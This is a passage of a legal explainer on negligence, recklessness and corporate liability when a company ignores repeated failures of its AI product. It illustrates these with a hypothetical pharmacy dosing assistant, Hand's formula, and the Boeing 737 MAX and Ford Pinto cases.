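# Negligence liability when a company knows its AI product keeps failing

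## What negligence is, and the graver degrees of fault

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take, which harms someone the defendant had a duty to protect. In the United States, Britain and other common-law countries, where judges make much of the law as they decide cases, it is the usual ground on which an injured person sues a business over an accident. The law also recognises graver kinds of fault, which differ from negligence mostly in how much the defendant knew about the danger. Each American state has its own version of these rules. California's are among the easier to read because the state's Judicial Council publishes the instructions that judges give to juries.

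A hypothetical company sells pharmacies an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines. In January a pharmacist reports that the assistant recommended ten times the right dose of a children's painkiller. By June the company has forty reports of the same mistake. Support staff log each one and apologise, but nobody changes the product or warns the other pharmacies. In July a father follows the assistant's advice and his daughter ends up in hospital.

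### What the family has to prove

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the state's standard jury instruction, covers only the last three because the judge decides whether a duty exists.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given class of people. In California everyone has one by default, and judges make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them. The family should have little trouble showing that the company owed a duty, because it supplied a product that advises on doses, and the people who take those doses are obviously at risk. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) similarly argues that AI developers across the states already owe reasonable care to everyone whose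 person or property they foreseeably put at risk.

The duty does not cover every failure. In 2019, after a gas leak, California's Supreme Court held that the gas company had no duty to guard against purely economic losses, so a company may owe no duty when its AI tool only loses a shop some sales, even if it would owe one had the tool injured a customer. When a third person causes the harm, a California company generally has a duty to prevent it only if the company has a special relationship with that person or with the victim. Knowing about a danger also does not create a duty in every state. In *Quiroz v. ALCOA* (2018), the Arizona Supreme Court held that an employer owed the public no duty over secondary exposure to asbestos, and that foreseeability (whether a reasonable company would have expected this general kind of harm) plays no part in deciding whether a duty exists.

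The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law from the American Law Institute, also moves foreseeability from duty to breach, as Steenson (2023) explains in the *Mississippi Law Journal*. California considers foreseeability under both duty and breach. The judge first asks whether this kind of carelessness generally tends to cause this kind of harm, and the jury then asks whether the particular company should have expected injury.

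Breach is conduct below the standard of care, the amount of care the law required in the circumstances. H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter of an open casebook, reproduces the Restatement's main factors for judging it: how likely and how severe the harm looked, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. The forty reports are the family's best evidence on this point because they prove notice, meaning that the company knew of the danger (actual notice) or should have known (constructive notice). The family's lawyers would also want to learn who read the reports and what a fix would have cost. They would want to know what competitors do about the same problem too, because courts treat a failure to follow an industry's own safety practices as strong evidence of negligence.

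To prove causation, the family must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is close enough for the law to count it. A record of the conversation and the hospital's blood tests would link the dose to the injury. But the breach here is the failure to act on the reports, so the family must also show that a fix or a warning would probably have prevented the girl's injury. Causation will be harder to prove in many other AI cases. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, someone who loses her bank login to a thief may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone whose, and several companies may stand between the developer and the victim.

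Damage is the simplest part to prove, usually with medical records and bills. Without it there is no claim, however careless the company was. If pharmacists caught the first forty mistakes before anyone was harmed, nobody can sue over those mistakes, but the family can use all forty as evidence in its own case.

### From carelessness to intent

Ordinary negligence does not require a bad state of mind. A company that never considered dosing errors can be negligent if a reasonable company would have considered them.

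Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care. Most courts treat it as differing from ordinary negligence only in degree, according to the authorities collected in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 425. "Gross Negligence" Explained* (2025). California courts apply the label fairly sparingly. In disputes over liability waivers, they have held that failing to guard against a dangerous condition, or to warn of it, typically does not qualify, while actively concealing a known risk can. By that standard, the pharmacy company's silence might be ordinary negligence, but a sales email promising "no known dosing errors" would bring its conduct much closer to gross negligence. The distinction matters to any business whose customers sign away their right to sue, because a waiver in California can cover ordinary negligence but not gross negligence.

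A defendant is reckless when they know of a substantial and unjustified risk and decide to run it. *Recklessness* (2022), a Massachusetts jury instruction for civil cases, describes this as different in kind from negligence. Negligence can come from inadvertence or incompetence, while recklessness requires consciously choosing a course of action highly likely to cause someone serious injury or death. Motive can also matter. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained* cites a 2016 case about a facility for elderly patients, in which an appeal court held that jurors may see knowingly breaking staffing rules to cut costs as "qualitatively different than simple negligence".

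The law on how much awareness recklessness requires in civil cases is less settled than the definition suggests. Massachusetts jurors can find recklessness when the defendant only had reason to know the facts, if the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable company. Rapp argues in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that courts have struggled for two hundred years to interpret recklessness precisely.

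Intent is the gravest degree of fault. In tort law, the law of civil wrongs, a defendant can intend a result without wanting it, if the defendant is substantially certain that it will follow. Creating a risk of that result isn't enough, according to the summary of *Garratt v. Dailey* in Justia's *Torts Cases Outline*. An AI company with a faulty product will rarely be substantially certain that it will hurt someone. The company may know that somebody could well get hurt, which is recklessness at most.

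### Seeing the risk and failing to see it

Criminal negligence, despite its name, is a less serious fault than recklessness. It is a failure to perceive a serious risk, so far below reasonable care that the state punishes it as a crime. The clearest definitions are in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. It has force only where a legislature adopts it, as the Pennsylvania General Assembly did, with small changes, in *General requirements of culpability*. But it has been widely copied, and *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) describes its culpability provisions as the part of the Code that has most influenced American criminal law.

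Section 2.02 lists four mental states: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Recklessness and negligence both involve a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. They differ only in that a reckless person "consciously disregards" the risk, while a negligent person "should be aware" of it but isn't. If a statute does not specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness, so failing to notice a danger is a crime only where the legislature has made it one. California requires less for some offences. Its judges use the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 253. Union of Act and Intent* for crimes of criminal, gross or even ordinary negligence.

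A company charged with recklessness would naturally say that it didn't see the danger, but forty reports in its complaints log make that hard to believe. If it knew of the failures, it therefore looks more reckless than negligent. It cannot escape a negligence charge by arguing that it was fully aware of the danger, since under the Code proof of a graver mental state also satisfies a lesser one. Deliberately not investigating the reports does not help much either, because where an offence requires knowledge of a fact, awareness of a high probability that the fact is so is enough, unless the person actually believes that it is not.

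Recklessness requires more than knowing about past failures. A prosecutor has to prove that the company's engineers consciously disregarded a substantial risk. The engineers may have read the reports, shipped a fix and honestly believed that it worked, or they may have concluded that pharmacists would catch every error. Even if those judgments were poor, the risk they were aware of would have been smaller.

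The California case of *People v. Knoller* gives some idea of how strong the facts may have to be. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, recounts about thirty earlier incidents in which the dogs threatened people or other animals or were out of control, and says several people had told Knoller to muzzle or train them. The state's Supreme Court held in 2007 that the mental state for murder in such a case requires "awareness of engaging in conduct that endangers the life of another". *Artificial Guilt?* suggests that an AI developer might be exposed to criminal liability on comparable facts, where it had repeated, credible warnings of specific and serious harm and chose not to adopt feasible safeguards, but rates the present risk to developers as low.

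### Damages, fines and prison

A defendant liable for ordinary negligence pays compensation for the harm. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter worse conduct. In California, the claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud. Under section 3294 of the Civil Code, as published by FindLaw, malice includes "despicable" conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* (2023) explains that disregard means being aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failing to avoid them. This standard is close to recklessness, which is why internal warnings matter so much to the size of a verdict, as they did in *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case about the Pinto car. Massachusetts has a lower threshold where someone has died, because gross negligence can then support punitive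 damages.

A criminal conviction brings fines for companies, and fines or prison for individuals. The person charged isn't always an executive. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service.

Courts also require different levels of certainty. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the three American standards in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. The Court reasoned that society has little stake in who wins a dispute over money, so the two sides share the risk of a mistake about equally. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt because society chooses to bear almost all of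 that risk. The "clear and convincing" standard, which California requires for punitive damages, is between the two. The Court acknowledged that no study had directly tested how well jurors understand these differences. Even so, a company can lose a civil suit and be acquitted in a criminal trial on the same evidence.

### What a company knows

A company has no mind, so the law attributes to it what its people know and do. In *New York Central* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may charge a corporation with "the knowledge and purposes of their agents", as long as the agents were acting within their authority. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* treats this ruling as the origin of the doctrine. If one support worker at the pharmacy company learned of the dosing error on the job, the law would generally treat the company as knowing of it. In a negligence suit, the family may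 not need to prove that any employee knew, because constructive notice is enough. A court can treat the company as knowing what it would have learned by reading its own complaints, as a reasonable company would.

Punitive damages require wrongdoing by someone more senior. In California, an officer, director or "managing agent" must have committed, authorised or knowingly approved the conduct. A managing agent is an employee with enough independent authority to determine corporate policy, and supervising a large staff is not enough by itself. The support worker's knowledge would therefore help the family win compensation but do little to help them win punitive damages. For those, their lawyers would look for an email showing that the forty reports reached someone who could have withdrawn the product.

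Sometimes no single employee knows all the relevant facts. For example, support staff may know about the complaints but think that each is a one-off, while an engineer knows that the model misreads decimal points but has never seen a complaint. The leading case on whether a court can combine what different employees know is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several smaller checks at once, and the bank failed to file the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within their jobs. The bank objected that this would mean convicting it merely for poor internal communication. The appeal court upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies routinely divide up knowledge and cannot plead innocence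 on that ground.

The trial judge also allowed jurors to find that the bank had acted willfully if it showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. They were to consider how it trained staff, whether it checked compliance and how it responded to new information. The jury acquitted the two head tellers and convicted the bank. This second route may be more dangerous for a company that does not act on complaints, because it depends on the organisation's behaviour and does not require a guilty individual.

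Later courts have been cautious. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026), written by defence lawyers, finds that some judges will pool employees' knowledge, but that they have generally refused to infer criminal intent by combining what employees each innocently knew. Even the *Bank of New England* conviction may not have needed pooling, as there was testimony that one head teller had deliberately skipped a report because the man was "a good customer". The paper also reports that in 2025 senior Justice Department officials spoke against prosecuting companies for knowledge spread among employees, but left room for exceptions.

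Diamantis argues in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that requiring one guilty employee discourages companies from letting any employee learn too much. Courts reduce this incentive somewhat because they are reluctant to protect a business that deliberately walls off information. NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* raises the harder question of whether a company that holds all the facts also knows the conclusion that follows from them if nobody drew it. Repeated AI failures raise this question because someone has to infer the pattern from separate reports. If nobody did, the company could escape criminal liability. That defense is much less useful in a negligence case, since the jury can ask whether a reasonable company would have put the reports together.

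### Claims that need no proof of carelessness

Many complaints plead strict liability alongside negligence. Strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm without proof of carelessness, and against manufacturers it is most commonly used for defective products. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so every copy has it, unlike a fault in one badly made unit. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025), the instruction for negligent design and manufacture, has an optional "also" in its opening line for cases that include both kinds of claim. The boundary between strict liability and negligence is blurry because product liability law in most states mixes strict rules with others that resemble negligence.

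A product liability claim also requires the AI system to be a "product". Van der Merwe and his co-authors found little case law on software in 2024, and software then usually seemed not to count as a product unless it was part of a physical object. A claimant who also pleads negligence does not have to depend on the system being a product.

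## How known failures raise the care a company owes, with the Boeing 737 MAX

Reasonable care depends on how dangerous a product looks to the company selling it, so a product that met the standard of care at launch can fall below it a year later even if nobody has changed the code. The pharmacy company may have had no particular reason in January to add a separate check on children's doses, but by June it had forty reasons to add one.

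### Hand's test

Lawyers often explain the link between danger and care with a formula by Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, from a case about a barge called the Anna C. In January 1944 it was moored in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour and several other barges tied outside it. Men from a tug adjusted its lines, the whole group broke loose, and the Anna C drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but the bargee, its attendant, had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank.

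In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the tug companies wanted the barge's owner to share the loss because it had left the barge unattended. Hand (1947) reviewed about a century of decisions on absent barge attendants and found no general rule. He explained why with three variables: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L.

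Whether a barge owner must keep someone aboard depends on the time and place. A barge is more dangerous when a storm is coming or the harbour is crowded. The burden of keeping a bargee aboard includes his loss of freedom, since he has to go ashore sometimes. When the Anna C sank, the days were short, wartime traffic was heavy and tugs were constantly moving barges. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours and had to bear part of the loss from the sinking.

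Hand put no figures into his formula, and courts rarely do. The formula is mostly useful for comparing precautions, as long as P times L counts only the harm each precaution would prevent. For example, a warning that would prevent a quarter of accidents is worth a quarter of the expected loss.

Earlier failures raise the estimate of P and replace a guess about L with hospital records. They also often show which precaution would work. This can make B smaller, because engineers who know the assistant misreads decimal points can fix that instead of rechecking everything it does.

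### A worked example

The following numbers are only an illustration, and no court would calculate negligence this way. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million a year and would remove a risk completely, and each failure does $5 million of harm. Before launch, the company's engineers expect one failure a decade. The expected loss is $0.5 million a year, so a reasonable company could skip the precaution.

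The engineers can express their uncertainty about this estimate as a gamma distribution, a standard way to describe beliefs about an unknown rate, with a shape of 1 and a rate of 10 years. This gives their estimate roughly as much weight as ten years of observation with one failure. If failures occur independently and the underlying failure rate is constant, the engineers can update on new evidence by adding the number of new failures to the 1 and the number of new years to the 10. After one year with *n* failures, the expected failure rate is (1 + *n*)/11 per year.

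| Failures in the first year | Expected failures per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | $0.45m |
| 1 | 0.18 | $0.91m |
| 2 | 0.27 | $1.36m |
| 3 | 0.36 | $1.82m |
| 4 | 0.45 | $2.27m |

The fourth failure makes the precaution worth its cost. The product and the precaution haven't changed since launch, but a company that still does nothing is now careless by Hand's test.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the engineers' estimate had ten times as much evidence behind it (a shape of 10 and a rate of 100 years), it would take 31 failures in the first year to justify the precaution. Fewer failures should therefore be enough when a product is new and has little track record, as is true of most AI products. The size of the loss matters just as much. If the first failure shows that the harm is $15 million rather than $5 million, the expected loss rises to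 $2.73 million, and that single failure is enough to justify the precaution.

A company is obliged to take cheap precautions much earlier. Even at the level of risk expected before launch, a warning that costs $100,000 a year and prevents a quarter of failures would save an expected $125,000 a year. A company that does nothing until the fourth failure has therefore been careless from the start.

### What a count of failures leaves out

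A product with a low failure rate can still produce many failures if it is widely used. If a product handles a billion conversations a day and fails seriously in one out of ten million, it will produce a hundred serious failures a day, and may still be safer than whatever people used before. A company in this position can fairly say that the number of complaints mostly reflects the product's popularity.

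A low failure rate is a good answer to the charge that the product is unusually dangerous, but a weaker one to the charge that the company should have fixed it. A software fix costs about as much for a thousand users as for a billion, while the harm it prevents grows with the number of users, so a large company may owe a fix that a small one does not. The rate matters more for precautions whose cost also grows with use, such as having a pharmacist check every answer. Complaint counts are also unreliable, because many victims never report a failure and news coverage can prompt a rush of reports about old ones.

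A company may also have fixed the old failures. If three of the four failures in the example came from a bug that engineers have since removed, those three are weak evidence of next year's risk. Judges also look for similarity between earlier accidents and the one in dispute before they let a jury hear about them, which became important in the Tesla cases. But the company needs some reason to think the fix worked. If the same failure happens again, the company knows the fix was inadequate and will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the next injury.

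Hindsight is harder to deal with. Jurors know that the accident happened, which makes it seem more likely than it did beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this in a 1995 experiment, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, by asking people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. About three quarters of those deciding in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Among those told that the flood had happened, a majority thought skipping the same precautions was negligent. The researchers' attempt to correct the bias failed.

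Records of earlier failures partly correct for hindsight bias because they date from before the injury. If a company received forty complaints in the spring and the injury happened in July, jurors can read those complaints instead of imagining how the risk looked at the time. But they may still see a clear pattern in reports that looked unrelated when they arrived.

### Looking for trouble

Companies that investigate failures create evidence against themselves. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects the prospect of liability to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially worrying because society relies heavily on those developers to discover the risks.

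Courts deal with companies that avoid learning about dangers mainly through constructive notice, which treats a company as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a shopper slipped on a puddle of milk and could not show how long it had been there. The California Supreme Court held that because the store had not inspected the aisle within a reasonable time, jurors could infer that the milk had been there long enough for the store to find it. By the same reasoning, the pharmacy company would gain little by closing its complaints inbox.

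Actual notice must also concern the particular danger at issue. Everyone in the industry knows that AI models make mistakes, but a company needs more specific knowledge, such as forty reports of the same tenfold error, to identify a particular precaution. The more specific the company's knowledge, the more specific the precaution a jury can expect it to take.

Constructive notice does not entirely remove the incentive to stay ignorant, since ignorance can still help a company avoid punitive damages. The doctrine also works poorly for new kinds of risk, where nobody can say with confidence what a reasonable investigation would have found. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check developers' investigations before harm occurs.

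Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also protects companies that repair a product after an injury. A claimant generally cannot use the repair to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might hesitate to fix its product while a lawsuit was pending. The claimant can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that.

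The rule protects only measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit, so if the pharmacy company had patched its assistant in May, the family could use that patch as evidence about the injury in July. Courts have also generally applied the rule to the repair but not to the investigation behind it, so jurors may see an engineer's report on what went wrong even when they don't hear about the resulting fix. This leaves much of Ramakrishnan's concern unresolved.

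### What everyone else does

A company that ignored a known failure can be liable even if its competitors ignored it too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Their masters would have heard a weather warning if they had had working radio receivers, but most tug owners did not supply them. Hand still held the tug owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new and available device and that courts have the final word on what care requires.

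Industry custom is still evidence, because it can show what is practical and how much care experienced people think a risk deserves. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand left open whether the harbour's custom should decide if a bargee had to stay aboard at night. But custom should carry less weight once a company has information that the rest of its industry lacks. If only the pharmacy company has forty reports of dosing errors, its rivals' lack of a dose check is weak evidence of what it should do.

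Van der Merwe and colleagues note that, unless a legislature says otherwise, courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability.

### Duties after the sale

A manufacturer often learns of a danger only after customers have the product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) covers this situation in two sections. Under section 10, a seller is liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. Four conditions have to hold:

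- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and can assume that they do not know of the risk.
- The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

These conditions are close to Hand's test, with extra attention to whether a warning would work. The pharmacy company would probably meet all of them by June, since it has a customer list and could email everyone on it in an afternoon.

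Section 11, on recalls, is far more lenient. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has specifically ordered a recall, or if the seller has started one voluntarily and handled it carelessly. Recalls are expensive, and the Institute preferred to leave the decision mostly to regulators. States can go further, as California does in its standard instructions, which let a jury find a manufacturer negligent for not recalling or retrofitting a product when a reasonable manufacturer would have.

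Both sections assume that the product has left the seller's hands. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers supplies the product again with every answer, and it can correct or withdraw the model for everyone at once. A court may therefore see little reason to give it the leniency that section 11 gives a manufacturer that has already sold a million toasters.

### The 737 MAX between two crashes

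Boeing and its regulator learned that software on the 737 MAX was dangerous and kept it in service, and the case is unusually well documented. Two of the aircraft crashed less than five months apart. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. The company wanted it to feel like the older models so that airlines could save on pilot training. When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If that sensor falsely showed a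 steep angle, MCAS still pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it. On the Lion Air flight it activated more than twenty times.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of who knew what. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its judgments are harsh, but it draws on Boeing's internal records and on interviews with Boeing and government officials.

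Boeing had some warning even before the first crash. In late 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, assumes that pilots will react in about four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of having told the FAA. A Boeing email from June 2016 about repeated activation is a more ambiguous warning. The writer did not think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight the system and end up badly out of trim, as the Lion Air pilots later did.

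Most pilots had never heard of MCAS. The FAA had agreed in 2016, at Boeing's request, to leave it out of the flight crew manual. The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state, reports that a government watchdog found FAA engineers did not fully understand the system until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

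Boeing and the FAA both knew more after the first crash. By 7 November the FAA had identified the faulty sensor and decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA followed with an emergency directive the next day. Both organisations told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, without mentioning MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the omission left pilots without an adequate understanding of the system. She also said that an MCAS failure showed different signs from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, and that this slowed pilots' diagnosis.

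Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked about it. On 27 November its officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. One Boeing official said the pilot was part of the system and served as the backup if MCAS failed. The officials expected a software fix in about six weeks. When the second crash came, fifteen weeks after the meeting, the fix was still not in service.

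### The regulator's estimate

On 3 December 2018 the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet, even with the emergency directive in force. According to the House Transportation Committee, the main assumptions were a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a lifetime of thirty years, and one pilot in a hundred failing to respond correctly to an MCAS failure. The FAA let the MAX keep flying and expected a fix by July 2019.

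The FAA did not plan to leave MCAS unfixed for thirty years, so the relevant risk was that of a crash before July. The FAA's figures allow a rough calculation of that risk. If every aircraft carries the same risk each year, the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes in the life of the fleet amounts to one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. A fleet of about 387 aircraft, the number in service by March 2019, would then have had a little under a 3 percent chance of another fatal crash over the eight months to July.

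However, the chance depends on how many pilots respond correctly. If one in ten had failed to do so instead of one in a hundred, it would have been about one in four. Boeing's test pilot had failed in a simulator, and the committee's staff thought the FAA's assumption was far too optimistic. An independent review in 2022 raised the broader problem that the FAA's method produces very precise probabilities but uses subjective judgments in place of data, The Columbian reported.

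The FAA and Boeing both defended the decision when the estimate became public in December 2019. The FAA said such analyses tend to overstate risk, according to The Hill's *FAA review cited high risk of Boeing 737 Max crashes* (2019). Boeing said an FAA review board had judged the November bulletin and directive sufficient for the aircraft to keep flying. HSToday reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general later found the FAA's steps after the crashes consistent with its usual risk assessment process, but also saw room for improvement.

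Under Hand's test, whether Boeing was negligent depends largely on the precaution considered. Grounding the whole fleet for eight months would have been extremely expensive, and with a 3 percent risk a defence lawyer could at least argue that it wasn't required. That argument doesn't work for the cheaper steps Boeing could have taken, such as naming MCAS in its first bulletin, telling the FAA about the ten-second simulator test and recommending simulator practice on MCAS failures. These would have cost little compared with even a small chance of losing another full airliner.

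Boeing would also have had trouble relying on the lenient rule about recalls, because it was still selling the aircraft. It delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes, including the one that crashed in Ethiopia, which it delivered in November 2018.

The FAA's permission would have helped Boeing defend a negligence claim, but probably not enough. In December 2018 Boeing told the agency that its engineers had not fully analysed the effects of a faulty sensor, and had assumed that repeated activation was no worse than a single one. Boeing concluded that none of this broke the rules, and the FAA agreed early in 2019. Both may have been right, but complying with the rules does not normally settle such a claim. The estimate of 15 crashes is better evidence of what the FAA knew than of what Boeing knew. Even within the FAA, the committee's staff could not establish which senior leaders had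 seen it. Boeing's own notice came from the simulator test, the first crash and its work on a redesign.

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2022), after China, the European Union and others had done so.

### A fraud charge and an admission

Prosecutors never charged Boeing with manslaughter. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged it with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS while the agency was evaluating the aircraft. The charge was not based on Boeing's decisions between the crashes. Jurisdiction is one likely reason for the choice, because the federal manslaughter statute covers deaths in certain places under US authority, and the passengers died in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

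The case then went on for five years, as the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts. On the day it filed the charge, the Department filed an agreement to defer prosecution, in which Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts. The agreement included $500 million for the victims' families, whom the Department had not consulted because it believed they did not count as victims of the fraud. The trial judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that they did. The law defines a victim as someone the crime directly and proximately harmed, so his ruling connected the deception to the deaths.

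No individual went to prison for the deception. In March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, of deceiving the FAA, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report in a research guide from Union College. Boeing pleaded not guilty at a hearing in January 2023 despite its earlier admission, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Boeing Company*.

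In May 2024 the Department said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December. In May 2025 the Department agreed to drop the charge under a new agreement with Boeing. Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant, as Fortune (2025) reported when the case ended.

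The Department had argued that a conviction at trial was uncertain, according to an earlier Fortune (2025) report. O'Connor called this "unserious", The Texas Lawbook reports, because the government already had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer. He still concluded that the law did not let him refuse, and dismissed the charge in November 2025. The Fifth Circuit turned down the families' challenges on 31 March 2026. It held that the Department had respected their right to be consulted over the new agreement, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. Prosecutors can still bring the charge back if Boeing breaks the agreement.

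A second victims' fund, worth $444.5 million, was about to begin payments in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). The estates of all 346 victims receive equal shares, about $1.28 million each.

In the civil cases, Boeing accepted liability in November 2021 for compensatory damages to the families of those killed on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. It admitted in a federal court in Chicago that it had produced an aircraft with an unsafe condition that was a proximate cause of the families' losses. In return, the families gave up their claims for punitive damages, which would have made what Boeing knew between the crashes a central issue at trial. Juries therefore only have to decide how much Boeing should pay, not whether it was negligent. The family of a former United Nations worker was the third to take a case over the crash to an Illinois federal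 jury, according to Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*. The jury awarded them $29 million, as Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports.

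## Ford and Pacific Gas and Electric: criminal charges against two American companies

Unlike Boeing with the 737 MAX, Ford faced two juries that decided whether it deserved punishment for what it knew about the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small car it launched in 1970. A civil jury in California made what was then the largest award against a carmaker, and a criminal jury in Indiana acquitted Ford. Forty years later Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies electricity and gas to much of northern California, pleaded guilty to the involuntary manslaughter of 84 people.

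### The Pinto's crash tests

On 28 May 1972 Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway, with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw as her passenger, when the car stalled in the middle lane. A Ford Galaxie braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour and hit it from behind. According to the claimants' expert, the impact drove the fuel tank into the rear axle housing, where a flange or a bolt punctured it and petrol sprayed into the cabin. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw survived with severe burns to his face and body.

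The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) explains why the tank was so exposed. Ford wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000, and it rushed development so much that styling determined the engineering. It put the tank behind the rear axle with 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash, far less than in any other American car.

Ford then crash-tested prototypes and two production cars, partly to see whether they would meet a proposed federal standard that cars hit a fixed barrier at 20 miles per hour without leaking much fuel. At 21 miles per hour, a production Pinto's filler neck tore off and a bolt head punctured its tank. Pintos with a rubber bladder in the tank or a reinforced rear passed at about the same speed, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31 miles per hour. A September 1970 Ford report said the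 Pinto had the "most difficulty in achieving compliance" of the company's car lines.

Engineers in the industry normally redesigned and retested a prototype that failed. Ford put the Pinto on sale without fixing the tank, although its options were cheap:

| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Axle housing without protruding bolts | $2.10 |
| Shield between the axle housing and the tank | $2.35 |
| Stronger bumper | $2.60 |
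| Reinforcing members along and across the rear | $4.20 |
| Nylon bladder inside the tank | $5.25 to $8.00 |
| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |
| Tank over the axle, with a protective barrier | $9.95 |

For $15.30, Ford could have combined the smooth axle, the better bumper, the reinforced rear and the extra space. These changes would have kept the tank safe in a collision with a car the size of a Galaxie at 34 to 38 miles per hour, so they would probably have protected Gray and Grimshaw.

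### Malice without any wish to harm

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million as a condition of refusing Ford a new trial, and the appeal court upheld the lower figure. The reduced award was a little over a day's profit for Ford, based on its 1976 results. Gray's family received $559,680 and no punitive damages, because the judge had not let them ask for any.

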